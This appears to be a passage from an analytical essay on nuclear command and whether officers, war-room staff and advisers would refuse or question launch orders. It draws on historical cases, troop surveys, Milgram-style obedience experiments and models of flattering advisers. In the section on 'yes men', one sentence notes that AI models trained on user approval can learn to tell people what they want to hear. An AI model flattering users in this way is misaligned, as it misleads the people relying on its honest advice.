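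Milley described the meeting less dramatically in his Senate testimony that September. In Rev's *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript* (2021), he calls it a short meeting to "refresh" everyone on procedures that staff practised daily, and denies trying to change the process or insert himself into the chain of command. He had also immediately told the acting defence secretary about Pelosi's call. The two accounts are compatible, because Milley could have been reminding officers of an existing rule while making sure that nobody would act on a call from Trump without him.

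The evidence for this episode is far better than for Schlesinger's instruction because Milley gave the Senate a written account. In that memorandum, *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*, Milley (2021) writes that a decision conference "is required for authentication and to verify presidential orders". Its main participants are the defence secretary, the chairman and legal counsel, and its purposes include discussing "legality and proportionality". This supports those who, unlike Blair, regard the conference as compulsory.

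But Milley, who was outside the chain of command, had even less legal power than Schlesinger to stop an order. Because the chairman runs the command system and issues its emergency manuals, he could tell the war room to follow its procedures, but not to wait for his consent. Under the command plan that Trump had signed, communications with commanders went through the chairman "unless otherwise directed", so Trump could have bypassed him.

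Milley assured Pelosi that there was "no chance" of an illegal, unauthorised or accidental launch. That was too strong, because the procedures would stop an illegal launch only if the people in the conference resisted the president. Milley also told her that he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health, which seems to have been her main worry.

### The major who asked

Launch crews cannot call a conference. In late 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training to join a missile crew in California. He asked how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". The Air Force took him off the course and, although he requested other duties, moved to discharge him for failing to show "acceptable qualities of leadership". He left in 1975.

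The Air Force argued at Hering's hearing that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did, because he was a human being. General Russell Dougherty, who led the command in charge of the missiles, later recalled that Hering had always put conditions on his willingness to turn the key. Hering disputed this, insisting that he had always been ready to follow orders, though with a troubled conscience if nobody told him what checks existed on the president.

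Nobody disputes that Hering asked the question or that he lost his career. He had no launch order to stop, but his case shows how the Air Force treated a doubt that an officer raised in a classroom, with months to resolve it and no war under way. An officer with the same doubt during a launch would have a few minutes and would probably know what had happened to Hering.

### Two stories from October 1962

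An American crew questioned a launch order during the Cuban missile crisis, according to one disputed account. John Bordne, a former Air Force missile technician, served on the Japanese island of Okinawa, where the United States then kept nuclear cruise missiles. He said decades later that his crew received a coded order to fire on 28 October 1962, and that the codes matched. By his account, the senior officer, Captain William Bassett, was suspicious because the forces were still one step below the highest alert level and some of the targets were not in the Soviet Union. Bordne said Bassett telephoned to query the order and sent armed men to stop a launch officer at another site who was ready to fire, and that an instruction to stand down eventually came.

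The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the story in 2015. Other veterans of the Okinawa missile units then told *Stars and Stripes*, the US military newspaper, that it had never happened. Bassett had died by then, and no public document confirms the order, so the story rests mainly on one man's memory of events more than 50 years earlier. Even if that memory is accurate, there is no sign that President Kennedy had ordered a strike, so Bassett would have stopped a mistaken or unauthorised order by checking it. The story still suggests how a crew might doubt a message with valid codes, because Bassett reportedly compared the order with what he already knew about the alert level and the targets.

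The better-known story from that weekend is about Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo. American ships and aircraft were hunting the submarine in the Sargasso Sea. In 2002 the director of the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified records, said "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". He introduced this as "the sound bite", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, but people kept repeating it.

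The claim that B-59 nearly fired comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, who was on board and whose recollections appear in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). Orlov remembered the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouting that they would blast the Americans and die rather than disgrace the navy. Savitsky then "was able to rein in his wrath", consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. In this passage nobody votes, and Arkhipov does not overrule the captain. Orlov also said that Savitsky had ordered the crew to assemble the nuclear torpedo, a claim that the National Security Archive calls controversial.

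Arkhipov placed the danger later, after the submarine had surfaced. In a 1997 talk quoted by History News Network, he described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower and firing more than 300 shells. A searchlight blinded the men on the bridge. Arkhipov thought that Savitsky might have dived by instinct, and that once the boat was underwater nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at it or around it.

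The National Security Archive takes Arkhipov's talk, *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, as implicit confirmation that the captain could have used the torpedo, but notes that Arkhipov tried to avoid that subject and his own part in the events. He may have been protecting his fellow submariners. In the same talk, he attacked a 1995 newspaper article about their mission, headlined "In Case of Ambush—Use Nuclear Weapons", as a smear.

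The two eyewitness accounts make it likely that B-59 came close to a fight and that Arkhipov helped to prevent it, but they do not establish that he alone stopped a nuclear attack. In either version, Moscow had not ordered an attack, so firing would have been an unauthorised launch and Arkhipov was not disobeying Moscow. He was also unusually well placed to prevent a launch because he was chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, stood next to the captain, and knew as much as the captain did.

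### False alarms in the Soviet Union

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported several missiles coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. In the popular version, he saved the world by preventing a Soviet counterattack.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, agrees that Petrov was right but thinks the danger is "somewhat exaggerated". Petrov's crew found no fault in the equipment or software, but the satellite's visual image showed no launch. Petrov also reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely, that the Americans would not start a war with a handful of missiles, and that the satellite system was new and unreliable. The Soviet military had accepted it for service only nine months earlier. Investigators reportedly found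 that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

The alarm seems to have gone automatically through two higher command centres to the General Staff, with Petrov's assessment following it, so he could not have kept it from the leadership. Podvig found no evidence that anyone above Petrov was ready to treat the attack as real, and thinks they would probably have recognised the mistake without him. Even if the leaders had believed the alarm, they would at most have sent the preliminary command under their procedures, which is not a launch order. Soviet practice was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before retaliating.

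The last part of this argument depends on frightened leaders following their procedures. Podvig acknowledges that the system could technically have launched on warning alone. He also acknowledges that the written evidence on Soviet incidents is "virtually nonexistent", so he relies on memoirs and interviews. Still, the popular version is right only if several senior officers believed an alarm that their own specialist doubted, and nobody has shown that they did.

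Less famous incidents support Podvig's view that Soviet officers distrusted their warning systems. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East was showing his equipment to a senior party official. He ran the computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and it sent every higher command centre an alarm about a Chinese missile attack. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. In March 1979 the system registered calibration data from an American missile as a real attack. Neither alarm activated the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

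In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile force. Only one obeyed. The rest recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure. This shows that officers do not always carry out the orders they receive. But the order was to raise readiness, not to launch, and because it came from a malfunction, ignoring it did not mean defying anyone. One centre also did obey, and a leader may need only a few units to comply.

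### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar detected a large research rocket that Norway had launched to study the upper atmosphere. The Federation of American Scientists gives the dramatic version, in which a duty general passed the alarm to the top of the chain of command, all three nuclear briefcases lit up, and President Boris Yeltsin held an emergency conference with his advisers. The Russians realised their mistake after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision.

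Podvig doubts most of this. The radar did detect the rocket and probably raised an alarm, and a command centre in Moscow seems to have heard about it. But the claim that Yeltsin used his briefcase came from Yeltsin himself, the day after the launch. No disinterested and knowledgeable source has confirmed it, and there is some evidence that aides showed him that same day how the terminal worked. Tsypkin writes that control of the briefcase had become a symbol of political authority, so Yeltsin had a motive to exaggerate.

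Norway had announced the launch in advance. The alarm most likely arose because the announcement never reached the radar operators, who then saw a much larger rocket than Norway had previously fired from that site. Even in the dramatic account, no subordinate refused or delayed anything. Unlike Petrov, the duty general passed the warning on, and the rocket's path showed that it was not an attack.

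### The August 1991 coup

At 16:32 on 18 August 1991, the officers who looked after Mikhail Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase lost contact with Moscow. They were in a guesthouse about 100 metres from his holiday home in Crimea. Hardline officials had cut the lines and put Gorbachev under house arrest. When the senior officer on duty, Vladimir Kirillov, asked what was happening, one of the plotters' generals told him that the communications were supposed to be off and that Gorbachev knew. A KGB general said it was "none of your business".

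Kirillov's relief crew knew even less. They were staying in a nearby town without a radio, television or telephone, and learned of the coup the next morning only because a border guard gave them a transistor radio. They heard an announcement that Gorbachev was too ill to govern and had good reason to think this was false, but they still followed orders to pack up. By that evening, officers had flown the president's terminal to Moscow with its memory erased.

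In Moscow, other officers did more to block the plotters. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff supported the coup, but according to Tsypkin, the operators of their nuclear briefcases deactivated them once Gorbachev's was out of action. The operators also kept Gennady Yanaev, the vice-president who had claimed Gorbachev's office, out of the nuclear command network. The heads of the missile forces, navy and air force reportedly agreed to stop the plotters from sending orders to the strategic forces.

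Prosecutors later took testimony from the briefcase officers, so the events in Crimea are unusually well documented, but the reported agreement between the three commanders rests on unnamed sources. It is also unclear how much the senior officers acted on principle. Tsypkin thinks they were in no hurry to give the briefcase to a man who was drunk throughout the coup and might lose, because if he lost they would have to face Gorbachev or Yeltsin.

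No one ordered a nuclear launch during the coup. The commanders were refusing access to people whose right to command was in doubt, which is much easier to justify than disobeying a lawful president. The briefcase officers' conduct is more worrying because they had a duty to serve only Gorbachev, yet the KGB separated them from him just by giving a few brusque answers and cutting a cable. Tsypkin puts this down to decades of fear of the secret police.

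### Who had information, time and rank?

| Person or group | Main information | Time available | Position | What they faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkhipov, 1962 | The same as the captain's | Minutes | Brigade chief of staff | A captain with no order to fire |
| Bassett, 1962 (disputed) | The message, the alert level and the targets | Minutes | Captain | A suspicious order |
| Laird, 1969 | The president's order | Enough to stall | Defence secretary | A genuine order for an alert |
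| Hering, 1973 | What his instructors told him | Months | Major | No order |
| Schlesinger, 1974 | Concern about Nixon's condition | Weeks | Defence secretary | No order |
| Petrov, 1983 | Satellite data and pictures | Minutes | Lieutenant colonel | Doubtful evidence |
| Soviet commanders, 1991 | News of the coup | Days | Heads of three services | Plotters with a weak claim to command |
| Milley, 2021 | Pelosi's concerns and his own contact with Trump | Days | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | No order |

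None of these people faced a genuine launch order from a leader entitled to give one. Laird came closest, and he did not get his way. Those with rank and time, such as Schlesinger and Milley, were preparing for orders that never came. Petrov had good information but only a few minutes to act. His job was to judge the evidence, and he would have failed at it by vouching for data he didn't believe.

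In the successful cases, Petrov, Arkhipov and, if the story is true, Bassett all did what their leaders would have wanted. Neither Moscow nor Washington wanted to start a nuclear war by accident, so an officer who prevented one could expect his superiors to agree with him eventually. An officer who refuses a president's deliberate order can't expect that. These episodes are therefore fairly good evidence that people can stop an unauthorised launch or one prompted by a false alarm, but weak evidence that they would stop an unlawful order or a lawful but disastrous one.

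### Why the absence of nuclear war proves little

No leader has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, so the absence of nuclear attacks in the crises since then doesn't show that subordinates would stop a deliberate order. The record is as compatible with a refusal rate of zero as with one of 100%. If leaders had given ten launch orders and subordinates had stopped all ten, it would be hard to believe that subordinates stop fewer than about 74% of such orders, because at that rate the chance of stopping ten in a row is only 5%.

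False alarms have happened many times, but the absence of war does not show who deserves the credit. Suppose that a duty officer wrongly vouches for a false alarm with probability e, and that everyone above fails to catch the mistake with probability m. The chance of getting through n alarms without a war is

(1 − em)ⁿ

If officers are wrong 1% of the time and their superiors miss half of the mistakes, the chance of surviving 20 alarms is about 90%. The chance is the same if officers are wrong half the time and their superiors miss 1% of the mistakes. We therefore can't tell from a peaceful record whether the officers were excellent or were mediocre with good backup. Podvig's account of 1983 suggests that the backup mattered more than the popular version implies.

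The record is also subject to survivorship bias, because we can study only the crises that didn't end in catastrophe. If an officer's mistake in 1962 or 1983 had led to an all-out nuclear war, few historians would have survived to record it. Historians today would therefore see a record without such a war, however likely it was. The record is still useful because smaller failures would have left evidence. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated even for a single nuclear explosion if they thought it was an accident. Plenty of people could have survived the launch of a lone nuclear torpedo or missile and written about it, so it is mildly reassuring that none has been fired by mistake.

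The surviving stories are also a biased sample. Journalists and film-makers look for officers who refused, and are less interested in cases like the one Soviet command centre that went on alert in the 1970s because of a faulty machine. Armed forces also select which officers stay. After the Air Force discharged Hering, the remaining missile crews were people who had not openly asked his question.

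## What do surveys and obedience experiments show?

We can't learn from history how often people would refuse a deliberate nuclear order, so researchers have asked service members what they would do and have told volunteers in laboratories to hurt someone.

The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty American troops between 13 and 30 June 2025. Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, and Geraldine Santoso described the preliminary results in The Conversation. Only 9% of the troops said they would "obey any order". Another 9% didn't know and 2% had no comment. UMass Amherst (2025) counts the other 80% as understanding their duty to disobey some orders. The troops' most common example of an unlawful order was harming civilians, which 26% mentioned without prompting.

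Yet 69% of the troops who got the nuclear question first said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city. Some may have thought the order would be lawful, since the United States dropped atomic bombs on two cities in 1945 and punished nobody for it. Others may not have connected the general rule with this order.

The order of the questions provides a test of the second explanation. One group answered the nuclear question without any preparation. Another first answered questions about "manifestly unlawful orders" and the duty to disobey them, and 56% of that group said they would drop the bomb, 13 points lower than in the unprepared group. If the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, the earlier questions probably caused the gap. The column doesn't give the size of each group, but with about 409 people in each, the true gap would probably be between 6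 and 20 points.

The second group had learned nothing new about the city or the war, yet nearly a fifth of the people who would otherwise have obeyed seem to have changed their answer after thinking about the law for a few minutes. They may have held a principle that they didn't apply until something reminded them of it. Or they may have wanted to look consistent, because it is awkward to call harming civilians illegal and then agree to do it on the next screen. Willingness to disobey an order to shoot civilians also rose, by 8 points, when researchers told troops directly that doing so violates international law.

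A launch message contains no such reminder. Even if it did, and refusals rose from 31% to 44%, the chance of stopping one squadron in the earlier crew-voting calculation would increase from 22% to 50%, but the chance of stopping all nine would still be only 0.2%.

### Why the lab's two surveys disagree

The same lab also surveyed 750 veterans and active-duty personnel that June with the polling company YouGov. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports that 44% would comply with an order to take part in the nuclear bombing of a civilian city, 42% would refuse and 14% chose "other". Some in the last group said it would depend on whether an enemy had used a nuclear weapon first, or on whether they trusted the president's motives. Many would ask for more information, protest to their superiors, resign or go absent without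 leave, and one would "become violently ill".

The gap between 69% and 44% is too large to be chance. The most likely reason is that the second survey included veterans. The Human Security Lab's *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* describes a similar sample from 2024, in which 47% of the military-trained respondents were at least 65 years old. If the 2025 sample was similar, many respondents had left the forces decades earlier, so they had no military career to lose by refusing and no recent training to obey.

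The "other" option probably also accounts for some of the gap, because undecided people could choose it. But even if everyone who chose it eventually complied, the total would be only 58%, 11 points below 69%. The YouGov survey also asked when the law should permit nuclear use. If those questions came first, they could have had the same effect as the questions about unlawful orders. Events are a weaker explanation, since the two surveys overlapped and American forces bombed Iran during both.

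The 818 serving troops are the better guide to launch officers, though neither survey was specifically about people with nuclear duties.

### Milgram's experiments

The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments on obedience in 1961 and 1962. He recruited members of the public for what he called a study of learning. An experimenter told each volunteer to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the standard version, the volunteer could hear the learner screaming in the next room, and 25 of the 40 volunteers continued to 450 volts.

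Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment, and obedience varied widely between them. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of the versions, with 740 volunteers, and found that 43.6% gave the maximum shock. Several versions resemble parts of a nuclear launch.

| What changed | Volunteers who went to 450 volts | Closest match in a launch |
|---|---|---|
| The learner didn't cry out | 26 of 40 (65%) | A missile crew far from its target |
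| The volunteer read out the questions while someone else gave the shocks | 37 of 40 (93%) | War room staff who send the launch message |
| The experimenter left and could be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 (23%) | A president far from the crew |
| The experimenter left recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (38%) | A crew that receives only a coded message |
| Two experimenters disagreed about whether to continue | 4 of 20 (20%) | A general who objects during the decision conference |
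| Two fellow "teachers" refused first | 4 of 40 (10%) | A colleague who refuses |

The second row is the most worrying for a nuclear launch, because war room staff pass the order on for someone else to carry out. Almost everyone in the equivalent role in Milgram's experiment kept going.

The low obedience rates for a distant experimenter are less reassuring than they look. Once the experimenter had left, nobody was watching the volunteer, who could stop without defying anyone face to face. A missile officer has a partner in the same room, and the officers' superiors would soon find out if the missiles hadn't launched.

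Disagreement between authorities is more promising, but the two experimenters were equals, while a president outranks every general. The staff would also have to hear the disagreement, and in the North Korean example they would hear only one side.

Colleagues who refused had a much larger effect than colleagues who complied. In the standard version, 25 of 40 volunteers obeyed. That fell to 4 when colleagues refused, and rose to 29 when two fellow teachers urged the volunteer to continue. With samples this small, chance could easily explain the rise of four, but not the fall of 21.

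### How far to trust Milgram

Tape recordings of Milgram's experiments show that the experimenter often went beyond the four scripted prompts when volunteers hesitated. Haslam and colleagues note that many volunteers seem to have doubted that the experiment was real. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a July 2026 critique, argues that Milgram adjusted the procedure until most people complied and then reported the results selectively.

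These criticisms most weaken the claim that 62.5% of ordinary people would torture a stranger. The comparisons between versions are more reliable, because the experimenter's pressure and the volunteers' doubts were present in all of them. But the comparisons could still mislead, because Milgram's own notes suggest that some versions were less believable than others, and people who thought the learner was acting would have had less reason to stop.

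Later experiments have also found high obedience. *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, a partial replication in Poland with only ten shock levels, reports that 35 of 40 people pressed all ten buttons. Of the 20 participants who expected to swap places with the victim afterwards, 18 obeyed, compared with 17 of the other 20. Fear of retaliation made no visible difference, although an experiment with 40 people could miss a moderate effect. This matters because launch officers might also expect their own country to be hit in return. Another replication, *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026), found that people were as likely to follow harmful orders from a woman as from a man.

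Most of these studies tested civilians, and soldiers may be more obedient. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues, 2025) compared 53 Belgian officer cadets with 56 civilians. In a brain scanner, each participant heard a series of orders to shock or not to shock a stranger's hand, shown on live video, and earned five cents for every shock. The cadets refused less often on average than the civilians, although every cadet refused at least once and six refused more than 90% of the orders to shock.

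Five civilians also frequently gave shocks after the experimenter had told them not to, but no cadet did. If military training makes launch officers similarly obedient, it makes an unauthorised launch less likely but also makes officers less likely to refuse an unlawful order. The comparison with launch officers is imperfect because the experimenter was not the cadets' commander and the shocks were far milder than any in Milgram's cover story.

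### Would officers think the strike was wrong?

An officer who agrees with a nuclear strike has no reason to refuse it. In an experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, Americans read about an imaginary ground war with Iran. They chose between continuing the war, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, and ending it with a nuclear attack on an Iranian city. According to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, about 56% preferred the nuclear attack if it would kill 100,000 civilians and about 48% if it would kill 2 million. *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (Schwartz 2024) cites other evidence of majority support for strikes that save a country's own soldiers or bring a military advantage.

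Sagan and Valentino also asked whether people would support a president who had already ordered the strike. About 59% said yes in both versions. In the version with 2 million deaths, approval of the president's decision was about 11 points higher than support for ordering the strike. Some people who wouldn't have chosen the attack were apparently willing to go along with it, even though they had no duty to obey.

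*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) repeated the scenario with 2,957 Americans and varied the number of soldiers the strike would save, from 100 to 40,000. Support rose with the number saved, but it was already substantial at 100. The researchers then offered a choice between a strike that would kill 100,000 people, one that would kill 2 million, and continuing the ground war. Many people who had at first rejected nuclear use chose the less deadly strike because it looked mild by comparison, which psychologists call the decoy effect. Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command who worked on this research, told Scientific American that just listing different options could make nuclear use more likely.

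The decoy effect is a problem for General Hyten's plan to answer an illegal order by offering the president legal alternatives. If the president asked for a strike on a city and the generals offered one on a remote base, the strike on the base might look like a compromise. Officers might then accept a strike they would have opposed if it had been proposed first.

Carpenter is more hopeful about public opinion. In her blog post *The Nuclear Taboo*, she writes that the share of Americans who think nuclear use violates international law has stayed at 83% since 2017, and that information about the law lowers support for nuclear strikes even in scenarios designed to make them tempting. Both sets of findings can be right if many people would support a strike they believe is illegal. Similarly, most of the 818 troops accepted a duty to disobey some orders, but most were also willing to bomb a city.

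### Refusing when nobody has mentioned it

People seem much more likely to refuse if someone has told them they can. In pilot studies by Tricoche and colleagues, nobody disobeyed, because participants thought refusing would spoil the experiment. The researchers had to add a sentence saying that participants were not obliged to follow the instructions.

Simulations of a president's decision show something similar. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, designed The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation in which the participant plays the president and has about 15 minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. Aides present three options for a strike. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security says that Weiner and Kütt tested the simulation in late 2021 on Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington.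 In an interview reproduced in the International Society for Presence Research's *‘15 minutes to save the world’*, Kütt said that most participants chose an option that escalated the war and "only very few decided not to respond".

Weiner then ran a survey experiment in which some people saw a list of options that included "don't launch" and others saw a list of only strikes. More people declined to launch when the list included that option. Many of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths, so Weiner concluded that they had wanted no strike but hadn't thought to ask for that option.

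A launch crew's procedure probably has the same gap. It covers what to do with a message whose codes don't match, but an officer who believes a valid order is unlawful would have to think of refusing without prompting, within a few minutes. War room staff are better off if a lawyer joins the decision conference and asks whether the order is lawful.

The effect of a reminder may also depend on who gives it. *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership* (Oberfield, 2026) reports an experiment in which a pro-democracy message from members of Congress in both parties made American service members more willing to disobey unlawful orders. The same kind of message from military leaders had no effect, so a general's speech may not prepare crews to refuse. Congress could send such a message during a long crisis, but would hardly have time between a president's order and the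 launch.

### How refusal spreads

Criminologist Eva Whitehead studied real cases in which troops disobeyed illegal orders. According to The Conversation, she found that when some soldiers disobey, even indirectly, others find it easier to do the same, and that refusal is most effective when it is open. Her findings fit Milgram's experimental result, but the cases are a selected sample. If a soldier refuses, nobody follows and the operation goes ahead, the episode may leave little trace.

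In the earlier example, a president tries three officers in turn and needs only one to comply. In Milgram's standard version, 37.5% of volunteers refused at some point, and 90% refused after seeing colleagues do so. If those rates applied and each officer knew about the earlier refusals, the order would fail 30% of the time (0.375 × 0.9 × 0.9). If none of them knew, it would fail only 5% of the time (0.375³). The real effect of one refusal is probably smaller, because Milgram's volunteers watched two people refuse in the same room. Even so, the comparison suggests that a war room officer who refuses could make the order much more likely to fail by telling the next command post.

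Many of the troops surveyed imagined quieter methods, such as asking questions, creating a diversion or falling ill. In a missile launch centre, a convincing illness might work as well as open refusal, because the crew couldn't vote without its second officer and no replacement would arrive in time. But the other crews would learn nothing from it. Someone who announced a refusal and gave a reason would be more likely to inspire others, but would also be more likely to face a mutiny charge.

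Missile crews work in separate underground posts and have little time or opportunity to influence each other. Refusal could spread much more easily on a bomber base, where preparations are slow and visible.

### From volunteers to launch officers

Launch officers differ from the people in these studies because the armed forces have screened them, drilled them and told them very little about what an order is for.

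Screening is meant to keep unreliable people away from nuclear weapons. It should remove some officers who might launch without an order, but it can also remove those who might refuse one, as it did with Major Hering. Recruits who hear about cases like his may keep their doubts to themselves or choose another job, so the officers who remain are probably more willing to launch than the average soldier.

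Drills make the launch procedure familiar enough for a crew to complete it quickly under stress. An essay from NATO Rapid Deployable Corps Italy defends this kind of training on the ground that battle "demands unhesitating obedience", even when refusing would seem reasonable in civilian life. But the drills also leave the crew less time to think, and a few minutes of thought separated the two groups in the survey of 818 troops.

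*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* reviews several explanations for the obedience that Milgram found, and two of them suggest opposite effects of drilling. The first is that Milgram's volunteers were surprised, because they expected a memory test and suddenly found themselves hurting someone. Launch officers have had months to consider what they would do, which may make them more likely to refuse. The second is that people tend to carry on with something once they have begun. Drilling may strengthen this tendency, because a launch officer goes through several steps before turning a key and has practised them many times without hurting anyone. The second effect is probably stronger in a launch lasting a few minutes, since screening is most likely to remove officers who have thought carefully about refusing.

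Acting on orders may also weaken people's sense of responsibility. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) had volunteers take turns as a commander, an agent and a victim of painful shocks. They measured the volunteers' sense of agency, or feeling of control over their actions, through their perception of the time between an action and its result. It was lower in agents who followed orders than in agents who chose freely, and it was also reduced in commanders. In a nuclear launch, the president and the officers might each feel that the other is responsible for the attack.

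Lack of information probably matters most. Respondents in both surveys knew that the target was a civilian city, but a missile crew sees only the number of a war plan. If 44% of ordinary troops would refuse to bomb a city, and screening removed half of those people and nobody else, about 28% of the remaining officers would refuse. If only a quarter of those officers realised that the target was a city, the refusal rate would fall to about 7%. Both adjustments are guesses, but they show how poorly a survey answer may predict the behaviour of someone who doesn't know what they are being asked to destroy.

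### What people say and what they do

People are bad at predicting obedience. Milgram asked psychiatrists to predict how many volunteers would give the maximum shock. The true figure was about 500 times their estimate, which implies they expected only about one person in 800 to do it. They were predicting what strangers would do, but people may be just as wrong about themselves.

Surveys may overstate how many people would refuse, because someone who ticks "refuse" doesn't have to face a partner, a court-martial or the possibility that enemy missiles are already on their way. They may also understate the number, because some people who tick "obey" might find it impossible to kill when the time came. Carpenter herself calls it a "murkier question" whether troops would actually disobey, in a column quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*.

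The true refusal rate among missile crews is probably well below the 31% to 44% that the active-duty survey suggests, because crews would have less information, less time and more training to obey than most of the troops who answered. War room staff are harder to judge. They would know that no missile was in the air, and they might hear a lawyer or a general object, both of which should make refusal more likely. But they would also be passing the order to others to carry out, the role in which Milgram's volunteers were most obedient.

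According to *As Morale Sags, More Military Service Members Are Having a Crisis* (Mann-Shafir, 2026), organisations that advise American troops on their rights reported unprecedented numbers of enquiries about conscientious objector status during the war with Iran. Making such an enquiry takes more commitment than answering a survey, but far less than refusing an order. Conscientious objector status is also a route out of the armed forces, so an officer who completes the process will probably have left before any launch order arrives.

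## Why do leaders' advisers tell them what they want to hear?

Before there is a launch order for an officer to refuse, an adviser can warn the president that a strike would fail or that the enemy would retaliate. Giving this warning should be easier than refusing an order, since it breaks no law and defies nobody, but the president decides whether the adviser keeps the job. Research on companies and governments suggests that even leaders who want the truth often don't hear it.

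### Rewarding agreement

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast showed that a boss who doesn't want flattery can still end up with flatterers. The boss pays a subordinate to investigate a question but can't see the true answer when deciding the reward, so the boss compares the subordinate's report with their own impression. This is reasonable, because two people who have studied a question well should reach similar answers. But the subordinate usually has some idea of what the boss thinks, and can earn more by moving the report closer to it.

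A simplified version shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the president wants to know how many North Korean missiles would survive an American first strike. The adviser's own evidence has a typical error of e missiles, the president's impression has a typical error of l, and the adviser can guess that impression with a typical error of g. The errors are independent, and nobody had a firm expectation beforehand. If the adviser's reward depends only on how close the report is to the president's impression, the best report is a weighted average of the adviser's evidence and the adviser's guess about the president. The evidence gets a weight of

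g² / (g² + l² + e²)

With e = 10, l = 20 and g = 10, the adviser gives the evidence a weight of one sixth. If the evidence points to 60 surviving missiles and the adviser thinks the president expects 12, the adviser will report 20.

An adviser would report the evidence honestly if he had no idea what the president thinks (a very large g), and would repeat the president's view if he knew it exactly (g = 0). The worse informed the president is (the higher l), the less weight the adviser gives the evidence and the more he flatters, because the truth is then a poorer guide to what the president believes.

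The president can't easily correct for an adviser's slanted report without knowing what the adviser guessed the president believed. Ending the rewards for agreement isn't enough either, because the adviser would then have less reason to investigate at all. In Prendergast's model, strong rewards make advisers work harder but report less honestly, so the boss may do better with weaker ones.

Advisers' tendency to tell leaders what they want to hear is worst when nobody can check the advice. A weather forecaster finds out every day whether the forecast was right, but an adviser who underestimates how many missiles would survive a strike could retire without anyone discovering the mistake. AI models trained on users' approval can acquire a similar habit. The model of advisers' behavior leaves out one strong reason for honesty, which is that an adviser in Washington might die in the retaliation.

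### Why a ruler might choose the less able adviser

Prendergast describes an adviser who wants to please the boss, while Egorov and Sonin, in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026), consider one who might want the boss gone. They had argued in 2011 that dictators must choose between loyal and competent advisers, because a competent adviser can better tell when the dictator is weak enough to betray. Their new model extends this argument over the course of a ruler's career.

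A ruler is vulnerable to a challenger with probability q. A costly safe policy always protects the ruler, while a free but risky one fails if the ruler is vulnerable. The adviser gets a signal about the danger that is right with probability θ, which measures the adviser's competence. An adviser who reports honestly earns a wage w if the ruler survives, and one caught lying suffers a punishment π. If the ruler falls, the challenger pays the adviser a reward R, whose size the ruler doesn't know.

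The adviser gains nothing by inventing a danger but may gain by hiding one. After seeing a sign of danger, the adviser lies if

R > w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ) / qθ] × (w + π)

The term in square brackets is the odds that the sign of danger is false, in which case the ruler will survive and punish the adviser for lying. An able adviser's signs are rarely false, so a smaller reward is enough to tempt them to lie.

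Suppose the ruler is vulnerable 20% of the time and the punishment is nine times the wage. Suppose also that the challenger's offers average four times the wage and follow an exponential distribution, so small offers are more common than large ones. The table compares an adviser who is right 95% of the time with one who is right 80% of the time.

| | Able adviser (95%) | Less able adviser (80%) |
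|---|---|---|
| Chance that a sign of danger is correct | 83% | 50% |
| Reward needed for betrayal | 3.1 times the wage | 11 times the wage |
| Chance of hiding a danger the adviser has seen | 46% | 6% |
| Chance that the ruler loses power | 9.7% | 5.0% |
| Chance that the ruler pays for the safe policy | 12% | 30% |

The less able adviser raises too many false alarms but rarely betrays the ruler. With these numbers, the ruler should prefer that adviser if losing power would hurt him more than about 3.7 times as much as adopting the safe policy. Egorov and Sonin prove more generally that a ruler with more to lose chooses less competent advisers.

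The ruler then has to rely on the same people for everything else. Neither adviser gains by lying about, say, whether a foreign army will fight, but the less able one would still be wrong 20% of the time and the able one 5%, if they judge foreign armies as well as they judge domestic threats. Egorov and Sonin think disastrous wars come from this kind of incompetence rather than from treason.

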